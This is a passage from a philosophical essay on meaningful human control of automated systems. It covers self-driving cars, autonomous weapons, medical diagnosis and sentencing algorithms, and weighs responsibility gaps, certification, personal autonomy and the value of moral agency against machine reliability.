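The driver, the manufacturer and the lawmakers all had reason to want the car to brake for trucks. The car behaved as if the truck weren't there, so it failed to track their reasons at that moment, but this doesn't show that it failed to track them in general. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system responds correctly every time, and that somebody must set a reasonable threshold. Applying that threshold would require knowing how the car behaved in many encounters with white trucks under bright skies.

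Tracing means asking who could have known that the software might confuse a white truck with the sky, and also understood that they would have to answer for it. Perhaps the engineers knew of the weakness but thought the driver was responsible for watching the road, while the driver accepted that responsibility but believed the car could detect what he saw. That would be the same kind of gap as the one between the programmers and the commanders. Or perhaps an executive knew of the weakness and released the car anyway, realising that people would hold her responsible if it killed someone. In that case there is no gap, and the executive bears serious responsibility. To decide between these accounts, an investigator would have to find out who knew what, which the car's average record wouldn't show.

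This car had a steering wheel and a man behind it, but neither ensured that it was under meaningful human control. If a certified car without a wheel made the same mistake, the passenger could have done nothing, but the engineer who signed the safety case and the official who accepted it may both have known that the car would sometimes misread a scene and that they would have to explain themselves when it did. If so, the car without a wheel satisfies the tracing condition better than the first car.

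The account escapes the reductio because people can control a machine without overriding it. Lawmakers control a driverless car every time it stops at a red light, so step 2 is wrong that control makes a difference only when a person departs from what the machine would have done. Nobody takes the wheel from a safer driver, so the comparison with the drunk doesn't apply. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a person can be in control without being close to the event in space or time. Their account also lets people control a car by changing the road. If a car can't deal safely with cyclists, a city can give the car a separate lane.

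The tracking and tracing conditions justify human control, but they don't justify overrides specifically, so they aren't enough to support keeping the steering wheel. Someone who wants to remove the wheel can accept both conditions, as long as she doesn't infer from the car's safety record that nobody needs to answer for what the car does.

Research on drivers gives another reason to consider holding someone other than the occupant responsible. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, reports simulator experiments in which drivers' behaviour gave some evidence about tracking but could not establish tracing, because the way people steer doesn't show whether they understand and accept their role. Suryana also defends, as a proposition for debate, the claim that human operators will go on feeling responsible only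 while they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. This may be too strong, but if it is roughly right, a car's occupant becomes less suitable to be held responsible for it as the car becomes safer.

### Is this control possible, and is it needed?

In *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, Albrecht, Braun and colleagues argue that meaningful human control is incompatible with the highest levels of machine autonomy. They consider control meaningful only if an operator is significantly involved in the machine's decisions and has the expertise to judge them, which brings back the human whom automation was meant to remove. Their clearest example is the underwater vehicle. Nobody on shore can supervise each of its decisions, because water absorbs radio waves, sound signals arrive late, and cables have limited reach. Waiting for approval would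 forfeit the benefits of autonomy, and approval from an operator who cannot assess the decisions would not be meaningful control.

Matthias noticed the same difficulty in a system that detects lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. A hospital could close the responsibility gap by having an expert check every diagnosis, but if it had such an expert, it wouldn't need the machine.

Albrecht and colleagues nevertheless call meaningful human control the only answer to responsibility gaps that anyone has developed so far. They conclude that where such gaps are intolerable, as they may be with weapons, people shouldn't use highly autonomous systems. Where the risk is demonstrably low and raises no special ethical concern, they think other forms of governance can replace human control. They would find it hard to say what ethical barrier remained if self-driving cars proved safe enough.

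Albrecht and colleagues say that a human in command doesn't have meaningful control, because nobody controls the machine's individual decisions after deployment. This first half of their case is partly a dispute about words, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require anyone to control those decisions. But there is also a real disagreement about whether a person who only approved a machine can fairly answer for a particular thing it did. The best reply is that this person answers for the decision to approve it. An official who approved a car isn't to blame for a particular swerve, but she is responsible for having let onto the roads a car that would sometimes swerve, and she should be able to show that she had good grounds for doing so.

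Sparrow's moral premise is about what we owe to people we intend to kill, whereas a car that kills a cyclist does so by accident. That is a reason to demand less of cars than of weapons, but we should still demand something, because the cyclist's family can expect an explanation and somebody has to prevent the next death. The other forms of governance that Albrecht and colleagues have in mind could provide both, but only if identifiable people are assigned the work. Their position on cars would then differ little from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's.

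### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes leave a responsibility gap open when a choice is tragic. In a tragic choice, a person can't meet all their obligations and fails somebody whatever they do, like a doctor with two dying patients and time to save only one. People cope by pretending that the choice wasn't tragic, by handing it to someone else, or by making it themselves and living with the guilt and blame. Handing it to another person often just moves the distress to them. Danaher mentions the moderators who look at traumatic material on Facebook so that the rest of us don't have to. A machine feels no distress, so it could take over the choice with less distress for people, but only if we don't then trace the choice back to a person and blame them for it.

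The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that delegating a decision never reduces responsibility for the outcome. Hospital managers who choose a machine to draw up their budget are just as responsible for it as if they had drawn it up themselves. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate is separate from the decision that follows. When two farmers take a dispute over a field to an arbitrator, they aren't responsible for how the arbitrator divides it. Danaher also thinks it is often unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice, so there may be less responsibility to lose than Di Nucci supposes.

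The arbitrator is an awkward example for Danaher, because the farmers can ask an arbitrator for reasons and complain if he has taken a bribe. Handing him the decision is acceptable partly because he is answerable for it, and Danaher wants to give up that answerability in the case of the machine.

Another worry is that companies will describe ordinary decisions as tragic and use their algorithms to avoid blame. In response, Danaher wants people to discuss openly, before they delegate, whether the choice really is tragic. He also suggests insurance funds to compensate those who suffer serious and unexpected harm, though these funds wouldn't give victims an explanation.

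Even if Danaher is right, his argument about tragic choices covers few of the errors that matter for certified machines. The car in the 2016 crash failed to distinguish a truck from the sky, which was a mistake rather than a tragic choice. A diagnostic system makes the same kind of error when it misses a tumour. Danaher also says that people should delegate only when they are confident that the system is reliable, so somebody must still be responsible for checking that it is.

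### Moving control upstream

If responsibility doesn't depend on overrides, people could exercise control earlier, by deciding what a machine must be shown to do before anyone uses it. Missy Cummings, a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposes this for weapons in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She wants to replace the demand for meaningful human control with one for "meaningful human certification", and cites two military disasters as evidence.

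In April 1994, American F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a surveillance plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but that information didn't reach the controller on the same plane who was talking to the F-15 pilots. One investigation found that 130 human errors contributed to the accident. By any ordinary standard, humans were in control throughout. Cummings blames such errors on time pressure, incomplete information and psychological bias, and doubts that control under these conditions is meaningful.

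In May 1999, during NATO's campaign in Yugoslavia, the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a GPS-guided weapon, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had provided the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the reviewers missed the error. In planned attacks like this one, a team selects the target and a senior official approves it after consulting lawyers. The pilot mainly has to bring the weapon to the release point. Cummings therefore thinks the most meaningful control comes at the final approval of the target.

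Cummings proposes certification at two levels. A senior decision-maker certifies that the target is legitimate, and the designers and the military prove by rigorous testing that the weapon identifies and attacks such targets better than people would. In 2019, she judged that missiles aimed at fixed, well-mapped targets already met this standard. She judged that weapons meant to find moving targets were nowhere near it, because image-recognition software could fail to identify even a school bus lying on its side. If such weapons ever proved better than people, she thinks the military would be obliged to use them. She therefore accepts a version of the argument for deference, but with a condition about responsibility. The United States protects arms manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents, and she wants to end that protection, especially for autonomous weapons.

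Sparrow's article gives another reason to place human control at an earlier stage than the individual attack. He expected that armies would at first require a human to approve each attack, but would later come under pressure to drop the requirement. Combat may become too fast for human reactions, and an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator. Once one country has weapons that don't need approval, its rivals will want them too. Armies may therefore abandon this safeguard in the kind of war it was designed for.

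The embassy bombing also shows the weakness of upstream control. The humans made their mistake before the plane reached Belgrade, and the weapon then hit the target they had chosen. When control is concentrated at an early stage, errors made there go uncorrected unless somebody has a later chance to catch them. Cummings grants that people made mistakes in choosing the target, but says that the line of accountability was "quite clear". That is a good reply if the purpose of control is responsibility, but it does not address safety, which would require evidence on whether a last look by the pilot prevents more errors than it causes.

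The European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI state the idea more generally. As Albrecht and colleagues quote them, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs, other things being equal. Extra testing can make up for losing oversight meant to catch errors, but not oversight meant to make somebody answerable, because a test result can't be held responsible. For keeping somebody answerable, the stricter governance matters more than the testing.

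### Whether certifying, monitoring and withdrawing are enough

Suppose that an authority certifies a car, monitors its record and can withdraw it, but nobody can override the car on the road. Is that meaningful human control?

Control from a distance can satisfy the tracking condition, which requires a machine to respond to human reasons. Calvert describes how designers, regulators and society can control automated vehicles this way by updating them. If a regulator notices that the cars pass too close to cyclists and makes the manufacturer correct this, the cars come to respond to a human reason. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* takes the similar view that people directing drone swarms should have control over the mission's purpose, its boundaries and the morally significant classifications, "rather than over every drone movement".

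Tracing is more difficult, because an authority can follow all its procedures even if no one person both understands the machine and expects to answer for it. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose finding such a person by offering a prestigious office to someone who agrees in advance to be responsible for what an autonomous machine does. A certifying authority could create such an office and put its holder's name on each certificate.

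Agreement alone isn't enough. An office-holder who can't find out what the machine is likely to do has only volunteered to be the scapegoat. Cummings admits that nobody had worked out how to certify that an autonomous system performs better than a human at a complex safety-critical task. To the extent that this is still true, the person who signs is guessing that the machine is safer. She would need at least access to the test results and crash reports, the expertise to understand them, and the power to refuse or withdraw the machine without the seller's permission.

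*Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* argues that when human control over individual strikes weakens, responsibility moves to the people who set the pace of operations, the acceptable level of civilian harm and the rules for review. The law can in principle hold these people responsible, but only with evidence about the pace and the review rules, which armies don't disclose. A car company that kept its internal warnings secret would create the same problem, and whoever was nearest to the crash might then be blamed, even if they could have done little to prevent it.

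*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) uses the term "moral operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system should track human reasons, and says that when a car leaves this domain, control and responsibility should pass properly to a human. A car that hands over to its occupant therefore needs an occupant who can take over. The safe stop that the European rules require avoids this problem.

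If a named person understands the machine, has the evidence and can withdraw the machine from use, then certifying, monitoring and withdrawing it give that person enough control to be responsible for it, even if they don't operate it. But that person acts for the public's reasons, which may differ from those of the individual the machine serves. A patient who refuses the treatment a certified system recommends may know exactly who would answer for a mistake and still want to make the decision herself.

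## Control as part of personal autonomy

A patient who refuses a certified system's treatment plan may accept that the system is right more often than she is and still object that the decision belongs to her. If her objection is good, the reductio against human control fails, because that argument assumes nobody is entitled to choose the riskier option. A passenger who wants to keep the steering wheel in a self-driving car can make the same objection, but it is harder to defend because his choice also puts other people on the road at risk.

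### When to follow an authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known theory of when people should let someone else decide. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's, and answers that an authority is legitimate only if it serves the people it directs.

According to Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, a person should follow an authority's direction in place of her own view of the case when three conditions all hold. The "normal justification" condition is that following the authority leads her to act better, by the reasons she already has, than she would otherwise. The "independence" condition is that acting correctly in the matter is more important than deciding for herself. The "dependence" condition is that the authority bases its directions on an attempt to weigh her own reasons.

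Suppose a transport authority tells passengers in the certified car to leave the driving to the machine. For a passenger who only wants to arrive without hurting anyone, the certificate is good evidence that the normal justification condition holds. It also helps with a further requirement that Raz stated in 2006, that people must be able to know an authority is legitimate. A passenger can't test a car over millions of miles, but she can find out whether it has a certificate. (Kirby argues that other parts of Raz's work conflict with this requirement.)

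The certificate does not settle how much the independence condition matters, because the transport authority's crash counts do not measure the value of deciding for oneself. Raz includes the condition because he thinks people are "part creators of their own moral world". By choosing projects, commitments and relationships, they partly determine what is valuable in their lives. The importance of independence therefore depends on the choice. Changing lanes rarely shapes a person's life, so Raz's theory gives the passenger a weak claim to control the car. The patient has a much stronger claim to control her treatment, because it may determine what she can do for the rest of her life.

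Raz thinks a person can defer to someone else without losing autonomy. He compares following an authority to using a technical device, since in both cases people rely on their own judgement that doing so is worthwhile. On this view, someone who decides each morning to let the car drive is directing her own life, and she would have a complaint only if somebody else made that decision for her.

### Being right and being in charge

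The philosopher David Estlund rejects the inference that people should have power because they know better. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he calls this the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he argues that even if Catholics were right about what the laws should be, that wouldn't give them a right to rule everyone else. He thinks the same is true of economists. He proposes that expertise can justify power only if a wide range of reasonable people, including people who are mistaken about other things, could accept the claim to expertise.

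In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund accepts that bosses can be legitimate but denies that knowing best is enough to make them so. Caplan replies in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a better reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. These are fair challenges to majority rule, but they have little force against the patient, who isn't claiming a right to rule anybody.

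Estlund's point applies only narrowly to cars. A safety certificate doesn't entitle a manufacturer to order people out of the driver's seat, but a legislature could cite the certificate as a reason to ban human driving, because its authority doesn't come from knowing how to drive. The claim that a car drives better than a person might also pass Estlund's test, since people who disagree about religion and economics can still agree on how many cyclists died.

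Someone who favours a ban could also avoid the fallacy by arguing from incompetence. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes how the philosopher Jason Brennan does this in arguing that uninformed and irrational voters shouldn't be allowed to vote. He needs only the claim that incompetent people shouldn't have power over others, which is weaker than the claim that experts have earned power over everyone else. Driving tests already work this way. A learner who fails can't drive alone, but the examiner gains no authority over the rest of his life. The argument then depends on how competent a person must be, and whether a better machine raises the standard.

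### Risking only yourself

A certified system might recommend removing a singer's larynx because patients with her cancer survive more often after the operation than after radiotherapy, and she might still choose radiotherapy.

A patient may refuse surgery that the system recommends because it considered only survival, when she also cares about her voice. In that case the system fails the dependence condition, and its designers could improve it by asking patients what they value. But even if the system gives her voice exactly the importance she gives it and still recommends surgery, she can refuse. Doctors need the consent of a competent adult before they operate, even if the surgeon is right 99 times out of 100.

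The singer's right to choose badly gives other people a reason not to stop her from making a mistake. It doesn't give her a reason to make one, so defending the right is consistent with her trying to choose well. The reductio depends on confusing her reasons for choosing with other people's reasons for not interfering. Its premise is that her choice is worse than the machine's, and its conclusion is that she shouldn't have the choice.

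Bhargava and Berkey, who want to ban new ordinary cars, accept the distinction between risk to oneself and risk to others. They point out that their principle doesn't forbid riding a motorcycle merely because it is dangerous for the rider.

The line between risking one's own safety and endangering others isn't always clear. A patient with an infectious disease endangers others by refusing treatment, and a parent who refuses it may die and leave small children behind. Still, most refusals of treatment are much more like riding a motorcycle, which mainly endangers the rider, than like driving drunk.

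### The right to drive

The philosopher William Ratoff argues that it would be wrong to make people use self-driving cars, even once the cars are safer, affordable and widely available. He begins with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which says the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. "Harm" can't include everything that makes someone worse off, or the state could forbid a divorce because it would make one spouse miserable. So Ratoff takes harm to mean a violation of somebody's rights, and argues that people who drive themselves don't violate anyone's rights.

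Ratoff accepts Sparrow and Howard's claims that people have a right not to face unnecessary risks and that human driving will become an unnecessary risk. But he thinks the right covers only significant risks. For example, a man who jogs on the pavement instead of using the treadmill in his garage could knock someone over, but he wrongs nobody by jogging there.

Ratoff argues that driving falls below the threshold by comparing a drive to work with a drive for fun. A human driver imposes some risk X on others during a trip, and a self-driving car would impose a smaller risk Y. Someone who goes for a drive instead of watching television adds a risk of X, because watching television endangers nobody else. Someone who drives to work instead of letting the car do it adds only X − Y. So if the drive for fun violates nobody's rights, the drive to work doesn't either. Ratoff finds it obvious that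 the drive for fun is innocent, and notes how rarely a trip causes a death. In 2014, road crashes killed 32,675 people in the United States over about three trillion miles. He converts this to one death per 1.08 million miles, but his totals give one per 93 million, a much lower risk that strengthens his argument.

The comparison works for trips of similar length, but the argument then depends on whether driving for fun is permissible. Bhargava and Berkey say that driving on public roads just for pleasure is often wrong even today. They apply the same reasoning to someone who drives a Hummer past pedestrians when a smaller car would do as well. Many people will find this too strict, and Ratoff can fairly count this against their view.

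Ratoff has a more serious problem with the traffic laws he wants to keep. He thinks the state may ban speeding, drunk driving and cars without indicator lights because they impose significant unnecessary risks. But he permits driving for fun, so his threshold for a significant unnecessary risk must be at least as high as the risk of an ordinary drive. The state could then ban signalling by hand only if it added more than that risk, making the trip more than twice as dangerous as ordinary driving. Drunk driving may well be that dangerous, but signalling by hand and driving slightly over the speed limit probably aren't. Ratoff must either give up some of these laws or lower the threshold, which might rule out driving for fun.

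He also counts risk one trip at a time, while a cyclist faces the combined risk from every driver she meets. A libertarian can reply that if no single driver violates her rights, a million drivers don't either. But governments limit exhaust fumes even though one car's fumes hardly affect anyone, and few people think its driver has a right to be exempt.

The law professor Michael Dorf defends a ban on the simpler ground that it would save many lives. Ratoff replies that rights outweigh the general good. He says a government would have no right to take 99.9% of Jeff Bezos's property, even if doing so would make the world much better off. This analogy leaves out the people drivers kill, who also have rights and haven't agreed to the risk. At present, most adults who bear the risks of driving also impose them, so the arrangement is roughly fair, except to children and others who never drive.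 If most people travelled in safer machines, the few who still drove would impose a risk that others no longer imposed on them.

A ban would still need to do enough good to justify the burden on drivers. Bhargava and Berkey mention milder measures for the period when driverless cars remain more expensive, such as tax credits, an extra tax on ordinary cars, or government buybacks of ordinary cars. Under these measures, people determined to keep driving could still do so by paying more.

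Ratoff's argument, if correct, shows only that the state shouldn't force people to give up driving. He accepts that they may be morally obliged to give it up voluntarily. So the right he defends doesn't make it reasonable to take control from a safer machine, any more than a right to free speech makes every insult reasonable.

### Tolerating drivers who are worse than machines

Horst Eidenmüller, a professor of commercial law at Oxford, defends human drivers without dismissing the risks they pose. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Law and Autonomous Systems Series*, he considers a legal system that aims only to minimise the cost of accidents. It would admit driverless cars as soon as they were marginally safer than people, and then push people to stop driving. The calculation becomes less certain once it includes the joy of driving, which only humans feel. But his main objection is that people have rights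 that don't depend on such calculations, and that the law treats humans and machines as different in kind. *How Shall We Regulate Autonomous Machines?*, also on Oxford Law Blogs, concludes that a society may require driverless cars to be much safer than people while still allowing less skilful humans to drive.

Eidenmüller also shows how people could lose the ability to drive without any ban. Courts decide whether a driver was negligent by comparing her conduct with a standard of care. If they raised that standard to match the machine, she would be negligent whenever she caused a crash that the machine would have avoided. Insurance could then become so expensive that hardly anyone drove. Medical technology already raises the standard for doctors, and Eidenmüller finds this acceptable as long as it has limited effects on human activity. But he worries that the same process could eventually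 make it too risky to drive or even go for a walk. He therefore wants separate standards for people and machines, and suggests relaxing the human one.

He demands more of machines because we are necessarily surrounded by humans, but not by machines. That may be a good reason to be lenient with pedestrians, but it is a poor one for leniency with drivers, since nobody has to be surrounded by human drivers once machines can drive. Relaxing the standard for human drivers could also leave injured cyclists without compensation. A country that wanted to protect human driving could avoid this by requiring drivers to carry insurance that compensates cyclists regardless of fault, but some people would then be unable to afford to drive.

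### What people gain and lose when cars drive themselves

In *Autonomy and Automation*, Fossa (2022) argues that driving automation both narrows and widens people's autonomy. He starts from a 2020 report in which a European Commission expert group calls for cars to protect people's capacity to decide about their movements and to pursue their own idea of a good life.

Automation can restrict the decisions people make on the road. Fossa's examples include a speed limiter that a driver can't override in an emergency, a car that follows someone else's values when a crash is unavoidable, and a passenger who wants to avoid a particular street for privacy but can't. Automation could also let people who can't drive because of a disability travel independently. Commuters could use their travel time as they liked, and might have more choice about where to live.

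Fossa thinks these two kinds of autonomy support different designs. People need a car that shares control with them if they are to keep command over driving decisions. Disabled people often need a car that requires no human driver to gain mobility, since someone who can't drive an ordinary car is usually poorly suited to sharing control. Setting preferences in advance might give passengers some indirect command, but Fossa doubts it would be enough.

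The conflict over autonomy is partly between people who want to drive and people who can't. A blind woman loses nothing if her neighbour's car has a steering wheel, unless the law requires a capable driver in every car. If autonomy were all that mattered, a country could allow cars both with and without steering wheels, so the reason to forbid either would have to be safety.

The decisions on Fossa's list also differ in how far they concern only the user. He suggests that automating the distance a car keeps from a cyclist might restrict the user's autonomy, but the cyclist has more at stake in that distance. Choosing a street for privacy is much more clearly the user's own concern, and the user can do it without steering the car.

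People outside the car can lose autonomy too. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, discuss proposals to make human behaviour more predictable to machines, including wearable devices that buzz to warn pedestrians of danger. They worry that such devices would restrict pedestrians' freedom, and consider it unfair to burden people who had no choice about the arrival of driverless cars. A pedestrian could reasonably object to wearing one even if it made her safer.

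Chiodo (2021) is more pessimistic in *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)*. She notes that "autonomy" comes from the Greek for a law one gives oneself, while the root of "automation" suggests something that happens by itself or by chance. For Kant, autonomy was the basis of human freedom and morality, and it made people liable to blame. Chiodo thinks people now call their machines autonomous to escape that blame, using technology as a scapegoat.

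She gives an example from her own university, where she served on a committee that used an automated system to assess publications. The members knew it misjudged unusual cases but kept using it. She suspects they wanted to be able to blame the system for any errors.

Chiodo's treatment of cars is less convincing. In a 2017 report, Waymo said that people testing its partly automated cars had trusted them too much and stopped watching the road. The company decided to build cars that did all the driving, "allowing passengers to stay passengers". Chiodo sees this as an example of people becoming passive. But train passengers have always been passive in this sense, and they haven't stopped making moral decisions. Kant was concerned with whether people govern themselves by principles they can endorse, which doesn't require them to drive. The committee is a better example because judging was its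 job, and its members had found a way to avoid it.

### The reductio in reverse

Chiodo also asks what would happen if people let technology choose their votes as readily as they let Google help them choose dinner. Her question suggests an argument with the same form as the argument for deference but the opposite conclusion.

1. Suppose that whoever performs better at a task should decide, whatever the person affected wants.
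2. A machine could perform better than most people at choosing careers, spouses and political candidates.
3. So people should let such a machine make these choices for them.
4. That is absurd.
5. So better performance alone doesn't settle who should decide.

Step 2 needs only to be possible. The argument is about what people should do if such a machine existed.

Bhargava and Berkey can reply that they never accepted step 1. Their principle concerns only risks to other people, and choosing the wrong career doesn't usually endanger strangers. So the reverse reductio doesn't affect their argument, but it does refute the general claim that people should never displace a better chooser. The argument for deference must rely on that claim to cover the singer as well as the driver.

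Careers also differ from driving because the person has to decide what counts as success. A passenger names a destination and the car finds a way there. Somebody who asks a machine for the best career must first say how much she cares about money, security and time with her children. If the machine decides that too, it is like a car that ignores its passenger's instructions and takes her to the gym because exercise would do her good. That passenger would have good reason to want to be able to steer, however safely the car drove.

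Voting is harder to distinguish from driving, because a careless voter also puts other people at risk. Anyone who wants to ban driving solely because of the risk to others has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't support Brennan's proposal to exclude uninformed voters. Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* calls rule by those who know best "epistocracy". According to the critique *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Estlund objects to it partly because qualified people can't agree on who the knowers are. This is a reason to treat voting differently. A road authority can count injuries without settling what people should live for, but an authority that certified a voting machine would have to decide how a good government should weigh liberty, equality and growth, which is among the questions that elections exist to settle.

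Marriage also differs from driving because the couple's agreement is part of what makes it a marriage. A machine might know a woman's tastes so well that it picked exactly the man she would have picked. She could take its suggestion, as people have taken matchmakers' suggestions for centuries. But if the machine registered the marriage without asking either of them, something would be wrong even if they turned out to be happy together. A commute doesn't depend on the passenger's choices in this way, since she reaches the same office whether she or the car steers.

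## What would be lost if the machine never erred

If the infallibility claim is true and the certified machine never errs, many objections to the argument for deference fail. A doctor can't save a patient by overruling a robot that is never wrong, and a passenger who grabs the wheel can't be making the safer choice. Responsibility gaps also matter less, since they arise mainly when a machine does harm by mistake.

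Some objections to deferring to a machine don't depend on the machine making errors. The singer who prefers radiotherapy can still refuse the operation, and Raz's exception still applies to matters where deciding for oneself counts for more than deciding correctly. But the singer mainly risks her own life. When a decision affects others, it is harder to say what people would lose by deferring to an infallible machine.

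### Less evil or more agency

In *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil*, the philosopher Berber (2023) presents a dilemma in which people may have to choose between a world with less human-caused harm and a world in which they remain moral agents. She imagines a machine that can work out the morally best action for anyone in any situation. If everyone followed it, they would avoid the harm from bad decisions but would stop weighing reasons for themselves. Berber thinks the dilemma would arise even if the machine were much better than people but not perfect. She limits it to high-stakes decisions, such as those that could injure someone or violate their rights.

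Berber expects people's sense of responsibility to fade too. A doctor who follows the machine can say that it knows better and that other people approved it. Its engineers can say that they built something less prone to error than a doctor. So many people contribute to the result that each can feel it was not their doing. Some may welcome this, because hard moral decisions bring stress, guilt and blame.

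The dilemma has a parallel in theology's problem of evil, the question of why an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God would allow evil. One answer, which Berber takes from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, is that God allows evil so that people can have free will. This answer assumes that freedom leads to more evil but is valuable enough to make up for it. On this view, God could have made a harmless world of people without free will, and was right not to. Berber asks whether people should reject the machine-run world for the same reason.

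She admits the parallel is imperfect, because people who follow a machine still have free will and could start deciding again. But she thinks never using this ability would have the same consequences as lacking it.

The parallel is weakest for machines like cars. Plantinga's answer is about wrongs that people freely choose, such as murder. A driver who misjudges a gap in the traffic hasn't chosen to hurt anyone, so a car that prevents her mistake doesn't take away the freedom Plantinga defends. Even when people choose to do wrong, we don't usually think their freedom is a reason to let them succeed. A police officer who stops a stabbing doesn't wrong the attacker by limiting his moral agency.

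### From moral agents to moral patients

Berber relies on a worry that Danaher develops in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*. A moral agent can understand moral rules, act on them and take responsibility for what they do. A moral patient can suffer harm and is owed moral duties, but doesn't set and pursue moral goals of their own. Adults are normally both, while a baby is much more a patient than an agent.

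Danaher thinks agency is like a muscle, which weakens if people don't use it. On his view, a person who merely accepts a machine's recommendation exercises very little agency, though he doesn't claim that machines will deprive adults of their status as agents. He illustrates the danger with the film *Wall-E*, in which robots run a spaceship while its human passengers lie in motorised chairs, eating and watching screens. The robots seem to care about the passengers, so the danger doesn't depend on hostile machines. Danaher argues that suppressing moral agency would threaten some foundations of our civilisation. For example, one tradition of ethics, dating from the ancient Greeks, holds that a good life consists in developing traits such as courage and honesty.

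In *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity*, Chan (2020) replies that Danaher still has to show that people will rely on machines this heavily. This is a fair demand. A woman whose car drives itself must still decide whether to visit her sick father and whether to tell him the truth about his illness. She loses a few chances to be considerate to other drivers, but she is nothing like the passengers in *Wall-E*. A judge who leaves all sentencing to a machine loses much more, because sentencing is one of the main moral tasks of her job.

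The law professor Brownsword, in *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, bases a similar worry on human dignity. He thinks people express their dignity when they freely choose to do the right thing, so regulators must protect the conditions in which people can learn to do so. His proposals are much milder than what happens in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, to which his title refers, where people destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. Brownsword wants international agencies to monitor how smart machines affect these conditions, and national commissions to help each society agree on terms for using them. These measures suit a gradual loss across a whole society, and they don't require an override in any particular machine.

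### Berber's answer by degrees

Berber considers three responses to the dilemma. People could hand over their decisions, stop using the machines, or try to combine human and machine judgement.

She points out a precedent for handing over moral decisions. The law already forbids people to punish those who wrong them, because people are bad at judging their own disputes, and most of us regard this as progress. The precedent is weaker than it looks, though. When a murdered man's brother leaves the punishment to a court, a judge takes over the moral decision, but if the judge then leaves it to a machine, no moral agent makes the decision.

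Berber is wary of banning the machines, which might slow scientific progress and do more harm in the long run. In theory, she finds it most attractive to let the machine advise and explain itself while a person decides, but the explanation may be unavailable in practice, and people may die in an emergency while the machine waits for a decision. A person who disagrees with a far more reliable machine also has little reason to trust their own judgement, and may follow the machine just to avoid blame. The compromise makes even less sense with an infallible machine, because anyone who disagreed with it would be wrong.

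Berber suggests deciding separately for each use. Society might accept automated decisions where they would save hundreds of lives and reject them where they would only increase profits. She leaves open whether any benefit could outweigh the loss of moral agency.

Her examples differ in how much people would benefit from automation, but they also differ in how much agency people would lose. Braking for a pedestrian involves hardly any moral deliberation, so automating it could save many lives with little loss of agency. Deciding how long a burglar should spend in prison involves a great deal of moral deliberation. The dilemma is therefore easy to resolve for cars and much harder for sentencing, where it is also unclear what would make a machine infallible.

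### What "infallible" could mean

Almost everyone agrees that a car has failed if it hits a cyclist it could have avoided, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) quotes a textbook's observation that a car with a strict goal of safety would have to stay in the garage. Once people settle how to trade risk against progress, a car could in principle meet their standard perfectly.

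Triage, the sorting of patients when there isn't enough treatment for all of them, leaves more for people to decide. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients, each of whom is certain to survive with it. A 75-year-old will die without it but would live ten more years with it. A 30-year-old has a 50% chance of surviving without it and would live fifty more years if she survived. On average, giving it to the older patient saves 1.5 lives and yields 35 years of life, while giving it to the younger one saves one life and yields 50 years. Even if a machine predicted all of this correctly, somebody would still have to decide whether to count lives or years before it could choose a patient.

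Sentencing has a similar problem. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka discusses COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. It wrongly rated black people as high risk more often than white people, and wrongly rated white people as low risk more often than black people. Better predictions may not fully solve this. Cox cites a proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that, except in special cases, a risk score can't satisfy three plausible standards of fairness at once.

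A simplified example shows how two such standards can conflict. Suppose there are two groups of 100 offenders each, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will reoffend. A program labels each person high or low risk. In both groups, 60% of those labeled high risk and 10% of those labeled low risk go on to reoffend. The labels then mean the same thing for everyone, which seems fair. But to achieve this, the program must label 80 people in the first group high risk, and only 20 in the second.

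| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who won't reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 32 (64%) | 8 (10%) |

A harmless person in the first group is therefore over six times as likely to get the high-risk label, which seems unfair. Unless its predictions improve, the program can equalise these rates only by making its labels mean different things for different groups.

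A program that foresaw every crime would never mislabel anyone, so it would avoid the conflict between standards of fairness. But as long as people's future conduct remains uncertain, even the best possible estimates require a choice between those standards. Perfect foresight also wouldn't settle how much a sentence should depend on future crimes rather than the one already committed.

Berber avoids these problems by stipulating that her imagined machine is morally correct, though she notes that philosophers don't agree on a moral theory. Even if there are correct answers and a machine could find them, an authority would have no agreed answers to test the machine against. It could certify only that the machine follows a standard people have chosen. Those who choose the standard have a kind of control over the machine, even if nobody ever overrides it.

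### A right to a human decision

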